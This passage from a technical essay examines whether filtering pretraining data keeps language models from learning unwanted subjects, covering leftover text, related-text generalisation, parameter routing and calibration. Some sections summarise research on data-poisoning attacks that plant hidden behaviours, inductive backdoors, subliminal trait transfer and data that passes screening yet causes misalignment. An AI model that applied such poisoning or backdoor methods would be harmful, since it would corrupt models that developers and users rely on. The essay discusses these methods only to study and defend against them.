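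In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter removed about 8.3 million of the 89 million annealing documents, most of them from a collection of 31 million academic papers and abstracts. If "most" means more than half, roughly 13% to 27% of the collection was flagged. A developer who treated the collection as a single source would have deleted all of it, or 23% of the annealing tokens, at a 10% threshold, and kept all of it, including the biothreat papers, at a 30% threshold. Applying the threshold to each journal separately would probably work much better, because virology papers cluster in virology journals.

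Dropping a specialised source would also remove documents that the classifier misses, as with the hate forum in the earlier example. For a subject like this, the missed documents may be the most technical ones, written in terms that no blocklist includes. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the model would keep its general ability despite losing the extra documents, although Anthropic's results and those of Rathi and Radford suggest that its knowledge of neighbouring sciences would decline first.

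To test whether the knowledge is gone, the developer would need to compare the filtered model with one trained on the same number of tokens without the filter. Multiple-choice questions asked without showing the choices would reveal whether the filter reduced the model's knowledge, and further training on unrelated text would reveal whether any of that knowledge was still present but suppressed. Neither test covers a model that can search the web. The excluded sites are usually still online, so the developer would also have to block them in the search tool.

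## Learning from the text that slips through

Even the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* missed some of the text it was meant to remove, and a tiny share of a modern corpus is still a lot of text. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.01% is a billion tokens, or about a million pages of 1,000 tokens each.

A source-level threshold guarantees little about how much unwanted text remains. Each remaining source has a flagged share of at most τ, so with a 10% threshold, up to 10% of the remaining documents can be flagged, and the threshold does not limit how many unwanted documents the classifier missed. In the invented corpus used earlier, the 10% threshold left 1.44% of documents unwanted. The same share of 10 trillion tokens would be 144 billion, and the 3% threshold would still leave 30 billion.

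Most of the harmful text that gets past the filter comes from sources that look harmless, such as the general forum in the example, where 96% of posts were benign. The text is harder to find there, but a model may learn it just as easily, because developers normally shuffle documents from all sources together before training.

### French in an English corpus

GPT-2 is an early example of a model learning from text that a language filter missed. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this OpenAI model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The developers filtered out non-English pages, but the paper reports that about 10 megabytes of French remained, or 0.025% of the text. Some of it was inside English pages, such as an article that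 quoted a Canadian politician's post in French and then translated it.

To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 a prompt with a few English sentences and their French equivalents, followed by a new sentence. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 into French and 11.5 into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 into English. GPT-2 had therefore learned some French, but not enough to translate well. There was no unfiltered model for comparison, so it's unclear how much more French GPT-2 would have learned if the developers had kept the French pages.

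### Accidental translations in PaLM

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, made that kind of comparison for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Its developers deliberately included many languages but did not add the paired translations that ordinary translation systems learn from. To find pairs that had got in by accident, the researchers used software to label the language of each token, then compared the meanings of sentences wherever English and another language appeared in the same passage.

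Only 1.4% of passages in PaLM's 780-billion-token training data were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. The data still included over 30 million translation pairs, covering all 44 languages in the study. The true number is probably higher, since the search covered only whole sentences and only pairs with English.

Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models on samples of this text, replacing one kind of passage after another with other text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

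| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up 0.5% of the training text, and removing them cut the smaller model's translation score by more than half. The larger model's score fell much less. Even after the researchers removed everything their software recognised as non-English, the larger model kept almost three-quarters of its score, while the smaller model could barely translate.

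Some of that remaining ability may come from foreign text that the software missed. Some may come from similarities between languages, since the larger model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. Removal also affected some skills more than others, apparently because understanding a language takes less exposure than writing it. When the prompt included five examples, the larger model's score for translating from English into the same four languages fell from 47.7 to 25.8 on a measure of character overlap.

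### Exposures and capacity

A billion tokens of text that slips through the filter could state a few facts thousands of times or millions of facts once each. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how much this difference matters. They trained models with up to about half a billion parameters on biographies of people they had invented, so they knew exactly which facts the text contained and how often each appeared. They counted each statement of a fact as one exposure, whatever the wording.

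Models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. A large model is therefore unlikely to miss facts in the text that slips through simply because it has no room for them.

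Other text can still reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. Compared with models that saw each useful fact 100 times without this extra text, these models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each fact, a third as much after 300, and about three-quarters as much after 1,000. When the extra text instead repeated facts about just 1,000 people, it did not reduce the useful knowledge stored.

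Residue corresponds to the useful one-eighth in this experiment. If a billion tokens of residue contain one relevant statement per 1,000 tokens, that is a million statements. Spread over 10,000 facts, they give 100 exposures per fact, which is enough for substantial learning under good conditions, but spread over a million facts, they give only one. A filter should therefore be better at keeping a model from learning obscure details than well-known facts, even if it misses the same proportion of text about both.

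Labelling the source can also help a model learn. A special marker at the start of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to about twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to starting each web page with its site's address, which would let the model learn which sites are rich in facts. This modestly supports source-level filtering where developers add such addresses. A specialist site's address would help the model learn the site's contents, but a general forum's address would provide little information about a few unwanted posts.

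### Why learning can start abruptly

A model can see a fact repeatedly in training and still not learn it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web pages and varied the biographies' share of the training text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when their share was 25% or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when their share was 30% and 80% accuracy when it was 40%.

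Longer training hardly helped below these thresholds. At a weight of 20%, the smaller model still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. That seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models learned well from 1,000 exposures. The competing text probably explains the difference. Their additional biographies appeared too rarely to learn, whereas web pages contain many common patterns that can take up a small model's capacity.

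Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a choice about how to use limited capacity. Let r be the mixture weight of the biographies, p the probability that a given fact comes up within them, and M the model's capacity. F(M) is the lowest loss a model of that capacity can reach on the web text. Storing the fact reduces total loss more than using the same capacity for web text when

rp / (1 − r) > −F′(M)

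The right-hand side is the improvement on web text from one more unit of capacity. It gets smaller as models grow, so rarer facts become worth storing. If loss on web text follows the usual power law, F(M) = C + AM^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to

1 / M^(α+1)

In an experiment with facts of varying frequency, the measured exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Similarly, larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families generally knew about less popular subjects, as measured by visits to the subjects' Wikipedia pages.

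These results allow a very rough estimate for residue that makes up 0.01% of the training text. If the residue consisted entirely of such biographies, only about 75 could appear often enough for the 70-million-parameter model to start learning them. For a model 100 times larger, the number would be around 15,000, each appearing several hundred times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. This assumes that the exponent holds over the whole range. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in mixed collections such as Wikipedia, because real facts vary in difficulty.

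A frequency threshold would also help explain why halving the biology text in gpt-oss's training data had no visible effect, since common facts would stay well above the threshold. Removing a specialist site will have little effect on whether a model learns such facts, but may keep it from learning a fact that appears almost nowhere else.

Some behaviours seem to depend less on their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents designed to give models a hidden behaviour. The number needed stayed about the same as the corpus grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so their share fell about 43-fold. An attacker writes such documents to teach one behaviour, which probably takes up little of a model's capacity. Ordinary text that slips through a filter is more varied, so the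 same number of pages may not have a comparable effect.

### Errors in the flags

Rathi and Radford, whose token filter removed medical content, measured how much classifier errors weaken filtering. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They added errors by flipping its labels at random, so that the filter missed more medical words and removed more harmless ones. Flipping 5% of the labels, for example, raises the error rate to about 15%. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text.

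The compute slowdown, which measures how much filtering sets a model back on medical text, fell steeply as the filter's error rate rose from a low level, then levelled off. This makes sense because a filter that misses 2% of medical text lets through twice as much as one that misses 1%, while going from 40% to 41% makes little difference.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more text. Suppose a stricter cut-off raises the share of medical text removed from 90% to 99%, and the share of other text removed from 5% to 40%. The amount of medical text left falls tenfold, while the amount of other text left falls by only about a third. Rathi and Radford tested cut-offs that removed up to half of all tokens. With large enough models, stricter cut-offs gave a better trade-off between predicting medical text poorly and predicting other text well. But at any given model size,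 they made the model worse at predicting other text, and the strictest cut-offs did so most.

Lowering τ would also reduce residue, but it would discard whole sites. A developer may therefore do better to keep τ unchanged and apply a strict document-level filter to the sites that remain.

Document-level classifiers also seem less able than token-level ones to overcome bad training labels. In another test, Rathi and Radford trained a stronger classifier on labels from a weaker one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weaker one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified documents. Source-level rules usually count flagged documents, so they would have the same problem.

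Random errors may also be an easier test of filtering than real ones. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as slang or unusual technical terms, and could leave nearly all the text about one topic in the training data. A model would then see facts about that topic far more often than expected from the overall error rate.

Filtering set larger models back further than smaller ones in these experiments, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. Much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses, a possibility they couldn't test because their own models were too small.

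### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another approach is to keep the unwanted text in training but control where the model stores what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete that part after training. Their method treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved parameters.
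- Text labelled as wanted trains the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

The method can tolerate missed labels because the reserved parameters come to specialise in the subject. Once they handle most of it, an unlabelled document about the subject mainly changes those parameters too. The researchers checked this by measuring how strongly different texts changed each part of the network.

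They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. With the new method, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, had the same effect as 965,000 would in normal training. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for a filter. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

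A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The new method made the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the model's performance fell between the results of the two filters. The method also reduced general ability by as much as losing about 5% of the training compute would.

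The advantage was smaller when the researchers retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text. Models trained with the new method or the strict filter needed about 92 million biology tokens to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their small models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or help with dangerous work. They expect a model with the subject removed could still use facts supplied in the prompt, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could.

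A developer could apply this method to whole sources by sending sites above τ to the reserved parameters and leaving doubtful sites unlabelled. The missed posts on a general forum might then do less harm than after ordinary filtering. But if the developer wrongly labelled a support site as unwanted, the model would lose much of what it learned from that site when the reserved parameters were removed.

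## Whether removed concepts return through related text

A model may still learn about a removed subject because the filter missed some text about it, or because the model inferred it from other text that the filter was right to keep. If models make such inferences easily, removing every page about a subject might not prevent a model from learning it.

A removed concept could return in three ways, each of which needs different text to stay in the training data. A model can combine facts it learned separately, if all of them remain. It can infer an unstated fact from many indirect clues, if enough remain to rule out the alternatives. Or it can pick up a trait, such as a taste for risk, from text that never mentions the trait but tends to accompany it. Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for a model drawing a conclusion from facts scattered across its training data, with none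 of them in the prompt.

### Removing a grammatical construction

The cleanest omission experiments come from linguistics. Software can find almost every sentence that contains a particular grammatical construction, and even a small model learns enough grammar to be worth testing. These studies removed individual sentences, so their filters were much finer than a source-level threshold.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 of them in a corpus of 100 million words, about one in every 4,700 utterances. They trained some models on the whole corpus and others on a version without these phrases, adding other text to keep the number of tokens equal.

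The test gave a model a correct phrase and four faulty versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". A model passed only if it assigned the correct phrase a higher probability than all four, after an adjustment for how common the words were. Guessing would score (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. Models trained on the full data scored about 70%, and models trained without the construction scored 47%.

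Examples that the search missed could explain the 47%. Misra and Mahowald assumed it might have missed as many as 300. To test the effect of that many, they replaced 300 of the phrases with versions in the wrong order, such as "five beautiful a days", and trained new models. The scores hardly changed, so a few hundred missed examples probably made little difference.

Related phrases are a better explanation. English speakers also say "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", treating a plural quantity as a single thing. When the researchers also removed such phrases, the unseen construction became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a much larger amount of random text lowered its likelihood by less. Removing the related phrases also had less effect on models that had seen the construction itself.

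Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on many more constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*. They made 15 copies of an 83-million-token Wikipedia corpus, removed one kind of sentence from each, and trained 160 small models on these copies and the full corpus. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights". The models then had to choose between "a sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "a sketch of lights don't appear". Most filters lowered accuracy only slightly on the test of the construction they removed, though a few had larger effects.

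Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the text that makes up for such omissions. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence had counted for slightly more. For each of the same 15 phenomena, they found the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter would not catch (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained the model without them. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44.

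For the five phenomena with enough direct examples for this comparison, removing 60,000 indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 direct ones. One influential sentence for a rule about words like "themselves" was about television personalities who portray themselves. The filter would have kept this sentence because it lacked the relative clause the filter searched for. A content filter likewise catches pages about a subject but misses pages that only help a model infer it.

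#### When the whole pattern is gone

Broader omissions can have much larger effects. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the earlier studies, and removed four phenomena one at a time. At 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens, removal reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four. One of the three was the use of words like "anymore", which usually need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The model trained on all 5.6 billion tokens chose the correct sentence 86% of the time, compared with 54% for the model trained without such sentences and 50% for guessing.

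Differences between the filters probably explain much of the disagreement with the earlier work. Patil and colleagues removed these words from one setting at a time, for example after "only", and left them in others, while Sindlinger and colleagues tried to remove every correct use. A model can extend a pattern from one setting to another, but it has far less evidence to learn from when the whole pattern is missing. Sindlinger and colleagues' results come from a single training run at each size, and this test had only 100 sentence pairs, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall finding.

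Models can also fail to learn from indirect evidence. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) put invented words into training text and tested whether models learned to use them correctly. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, the models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

A language model can learn the form of a construction without learning its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested phrases like "he can't walk, let alone run". Small models that had seen "let alone" in training had some sense of where it could go in a sentence, but scored 4.9% on a test of what it implies. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the same test. A filtered model that sounds fluent about a removed subject may similarly understand very little of it.

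*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most of this research is about what helps a model generalise and neglects what stops it. That gap matters for filtering because a removed source may contain text that would have kept a model from a wrong conclusion. For example, a filter might remove a health forum where doctors correct a common myth.

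### Removing facts

Facts about particular people and places are less regular than grammar, so they should be harder for a model to recover from related text. Sindlinger and colleagues also tested this, using facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They trained a second after removing every sentence that named both halves of a fact the first model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one half, unless that name was very common. On the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported, accuracy was 20.5% for the first model and 17.3% for the second.

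That drop is a net figure, so it understates the loss. The full model knew about 660 of the facts, and the filtered model got 261 of those, or 40%, wrong. It also got about 160 facts right that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to the test, in which a model ranks a fixed list of answers. For example, a model trained with Warsaw removed from the text is less likely to pick it wrongly as the capital of the Czech Republic.

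The filtered model still gave correct answers for about 60% of the facts that the full model had learned. Some of these were probably guesses based on related text, since a person's name often hints at where they were born. Others may have come from sentences that the search missed because they used a different spelling or a nickname. The influence estimates suggest that related text matters. In the model trained on all of Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the most influential sentences for such a fact mentioned only one half of it, and 19% mentioned both halves.

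### Inferring a fact from scattered clues

A fact can also be implicit in a set of documents, none of which states it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover such a fact, with censored training data in mind. One of their experiments went like this:

1. They took five well-known cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless name, such as "City 50337".
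2. For each city, they wrote about 5,000 short questions and answers on its distance and direction from places the model knew. Paris, for example, is about 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known places were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained small errors, so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.
3. They trained GPT-3.5, a 2022 model from OpenAI, on these examples.
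4. They asked the model what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to write out its reasoning.

No single example identifies the hidden city, so the model had to combine several. One distance places the city on a circle, a second usually narrows the location to two points, and a third is normally enough to tell which is right. On average, the model named the city correctly 56% of the time. It also answered questions that depended on the city's identity, giving 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

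GPT-3.5 did worse when the clues were in its prompt than when it was trained on them. Given up to 200 examples in the prompt and made to answer immediately, it essentially failed to identify the cities. It therefore probably worked out the answer during training, rather than by recalling memorised distances when asked.

This experiment, though, hid only the name of Paris. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about the city, so it only had to use the distances to identify which known city was meant. A model trained without any text about Paris could perhaps work out that City 50337 lies in northern France, but it could not learn the names of the streets from distances. Clues could restore a removed subject in this way only if the model had already learned most of the subject under another name.

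The training data also made the task easier. Every example dealt with the same kind of problem, whereas clues in ordinary training text would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. In a harder version, the researchers trained the model on the outputs of two mathematical functions without naming either. The model did better than the baseline at identifying the functions, but still poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so that judgement may not hold for much stronger models.

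### Combining facts that remain

Models have since become better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Owain Evans's primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to recall 1989 and then that year's winner, Camilo José Cela. A later test, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that newer models can combine two or three facts this way.

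Whether a model can use a fact can depend on the direction in which the training text states it. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans describes models trained on the statement that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The models couldn't then say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, although they could when the statement was in the prompt. A model may therefore fail to combine a fact in its training data with other facts when the inference requires the reverse direction.

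Writing out intermediate steps makes it much easier for a model to combine facts, because each step becomes part of the text it is reading. Long chains of reasoning are still error-prone. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten facts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent and it cannot check them, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per fact, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore greatly increase what a model can rebuild from the same training data. Removing one of the ten facts would still prevent the model from reaching the conclusion, unless it could guess the missing fact or look it up.

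### Traits from text that does not mention them

A model can pick up a trait from text that contains no facts about that trait. The earlier version of Evans's primer describes a model that Betley and colleagues trained to choose the risky option in financial decisions. The training examples never used the word "risk", but the trained model described itself as "risk-loving". A filter that searched for discussions of risk-taking would have kept all of these examples.

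*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), also by Betley and colleagues, describes a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the model then acted as if it came from the nineteenth century in general. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless biographical details that together matched Adolf Hitler, and it took on his persona. As in the hidden-city experiment, the model had already learned about Hitler and only had to link the details to him.

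In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a student whose teacher was obsessed with cats could answer "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

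Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally required the teacher and student to share the same base model. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same parameters, a change that gives the teacher a trait also slightly changes the numbers it generates, and training the student to copy those numbers pushes the student's parameters in a similar direction. If the student starts from different parameters, the same push has no particular connection to the trait.

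The cause is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The effect has appeared in models from OpenAI and in the open models Qwen and Gemma. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outside researchers can look for the mechanism only in the open models.

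Subliminal learning should rarely affect a model trained on ordinary websites, because people wrote most of them and other AI systems wrote many of the rest. The risk is greater in midtraining and post-training, where developers often use text generated by a model closely related to the one they are training. A source-level threshold would not help there, because no page would look unwanted, so the share of flagged pages would be close to zero.

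Screening each document more carefully may not be enough for traits in general. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., Anthropic, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Nearly all of this research involves further training on small, concentrated sets of examples. In pretraining, the same examples would be a tiny part of a varied corpus and might have no noticeable effect.

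### Excluding a whole category

Some developers leave out a whole category of text, such as everything written after a certain year, which is closer to dropping sources than to removing single sentences. The Ranke-4B models, from a group that includes economists at the University of Zurich, learn only from text written before a fixed date, the earliest being 1913. Such models suit the study of reconstruction because they separate facts that can't be inferred from older text, such as the winner of a later election, from ideas that might be, such as a later scientific idea whose evidence was already in print.

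Later text tends to leak into collections that are meant to stop at a certain date. A library may list a scanned book under the year of its first edition even if the scan includes a modern introduction, and a newspaper archive may misdate some pages. If a model trained on text from before 1913 described a later discovery, researchers would have to rule out a leak before crediting the model with reasoning. Leaks are easier to detect by asking about the outcome of a later election, because a correct answer with any detail almost has to come from later text.

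*Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on DNA sequences instead of prose. The training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. The data still covered many of the organisms they infect, as well as viruses that infect bacteria, so closely related material did not restore the missing ability.

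This is good evidence that a model can fail to infer what was filtered out even when it has learned related material. But Evo 2 was not trained on biology papers and cannot reason in words, so the result gives little evidence about whether a language model could do better. It also doesn't show that the effect of filtering would last through further training, which easily reversed it in the protein models described earlier.

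### Moonshot's hacking filter

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with deliberately reduced hacking skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the model's weights and that concern about AI-assisted attacks was growing. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above the 33% that its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored.

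The new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor with the attack material, and it gained 48 points without it, or 83% as much. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the removed material. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passed 81% of the hacking test, so it clearly still knew how to hack.

The model may have rebuilt hacking partly from general programming skill, because breaking into software uses much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the differences in post-training. If so, removing attack material from the later training would not have removed what the base model learned from security blogs, exploit databases and forums during pretraining. Better training in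 programming and long tasks could then have helped the model use that knowledge.

### Leftover text or generalization

A model can get the same score on a removed concept by learning from leftover text or by generalizing from related subjects, but further filtering can help distinguish the two. If leftover text is responsible, finding and removing more of it should lower the score, and removing related subjects should make little difference. If the model is generalizing, removing related subjects should have a larger effect than removing the last of the leftover text.

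Misra and Mahowald came closest to testing both predictions, and their results favour generalization. Their models learned little from a few hundred stray examples but did noticeably worse when related phrases were removed from the training data. Generalization also seems likely for skills that draw heavily on other skills, as hacking draws on programming. The PaLM translation experiments could not distinguish between the two explanations.

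When a model still knows specialised facts after filtering, direct text that the filter missed is usually a better explanation than related text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on plenty of ordinary biology but did no better than chance on the stricter biothreat test, which suggests that related science was not enough to restore the facts. Halving the biology data for gpt-oss left a great deal of direct evidence and had no visible effect.

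Kimi K3.1 Pro's score doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, Moonshot would have to pretrain a model without the attack material and give it the same post-training. If that model also scored near 81%, general programming ability would be the likely cause. If it scored far lower, most of the remaining skill must have come from the pretraining text.

### Could a strong reasoner rebuild the subject?

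These findings bear on a common objection to filtering. Even after a developer removes all text about a dangerous subject, the model still trains on the surrounding chemistry, physics and biology, and on news reports and fiction that mention the subject in passing. A model that reasons well enough could work out the missing knowledge from this material, using the same abilities that make it useful for legitimate science. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove so much science or reasoning ability that the model was no longer worth having.

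The objection is strongest for knowledge that follows from principles. A model that has never seen a particular theorem may be able to prove it, and one that has never read about a type of software flaw may find it by studying how programs work. Grammar partly follows from principles, which may be why models recovered much of it. The objection is also getting stronger, because newer models combine more facts at once and make fewer mistakes at each step.

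The argument that removed concepts return through related text is weaker for knowledge that people could get only by observation. Nobody can derive the date of a battle or the combination of a lock from first principles. Much of experimental science is similar, because theory often leaves several plausible options and only a trial shows which one works. A model could list the options without being able to identify the right one. The facts that Sindlinger and colleagues removed were of this kind, and the filtered model lost 40% of them even though the test was multiple choice.

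Even if a model can't rebuild a removed subject without direct text on it, a small amount of that text may be enough for it to learn the subject. In the largest experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, a model trained on text without medicine needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That is about 100 pages of 1,000 tokens each, or roughly one part in 200,000 of its original training text. Predicting a paper is easier than knowing the facts in it, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* recovered facts far more slowly. Still, the result suggests that a model with good general training can get most of the way into a new field very quickly.

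None of these experiments tested the objection in its strongest form. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, had only 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the omission studies scored the probabilities that models gave to answers or sentences. Much larger models can now reason in writing for hours, search for missing information and run programs to check their work. To test the strongest form, a developer would have to pretrain such a model on data that excludes the subject, then let it work on the subject at length without access to outside sources. Comparing it with a matched model trained without the filter would show how much of the lost ability the reasoning had restored.

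Such a test could come out differently for source-level and document-level filters. A document-level filter keeps the harmless pages of a specialist site, which are likely to contain the closest related text, while dropping the whole site removes them too. In experiments by Misra and Mahowald and by Dai and colleagues, removing closely related sentences made it harder for models to handle a construction. A source-level threshold might therefore slow reconstruction more than you would expect from the number of pages it removes, though the model would probably also lose some knowledge of the neighbouring science.

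The benefit of filtering whole sources depends on whether the related text is in the same sources as the dangerous results. If a specialist journal holds both the results and most of the background needed to understand them, removing the journal removes both. If the background is in general textbooks and on thousands of ordinary sites where little of the content is flagged, it will remain in the training data at any plausible threshold. The model will then lack only the results themselves, and its ability to work them out will depend on whether they follow from principles or required an experiment.

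## Confidence and refusals on removed subjects

People will still ask a filtered model about subjects it never learned. The model can say it doesn't know, guess with low confidence, or invent an answer and state it as fact. All three lower its score on a knowledge test, so the drops in accuracy described earlier don't show which one happened. The difference matters most when a filter removes useful text by mistake. If that text was about a drug, for example, an invented answer can do more harm than no answer.

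### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the formula as

ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / N) × |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

where N is the number of answers, |Bₖ| is the number in bin k, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 400 answers with 30% confidence and gets 30% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 percentage points.

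A model can know nothing about a subject and still be perfectly calibrated. If it assigns a 25% probability to each option on a four-choice test and is right a quarter of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If it is 80% confident in its answers but right a quarter of the time, its ECE is 55 percentage points.

A general test could easily miss that second case. If 100 of 10,000 questions are about the removed subject, 55 points of overconfidence on those questions adds only about half a point to the overall calibration error. Ordinary models already differ by more than that. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.4 to 1.6 points in next-token prediction for ten models from the open Pythia family. A developer therefore has to measure calibration on the removed subject separately.

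Confidence is harder to define for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If seven out of ten answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

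They found that base models, which have had no post-training, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. Reinforcement learning in post-training broke the calibration, and so did having the model write out its reasoning before answering.

### Why confidence may stay high

Nakkiran and colleagues explain base models' good calibration as a by-product of training. If a model is 70% confident on some kind of question but right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss. Training should make such corrections when they are easy to learn.

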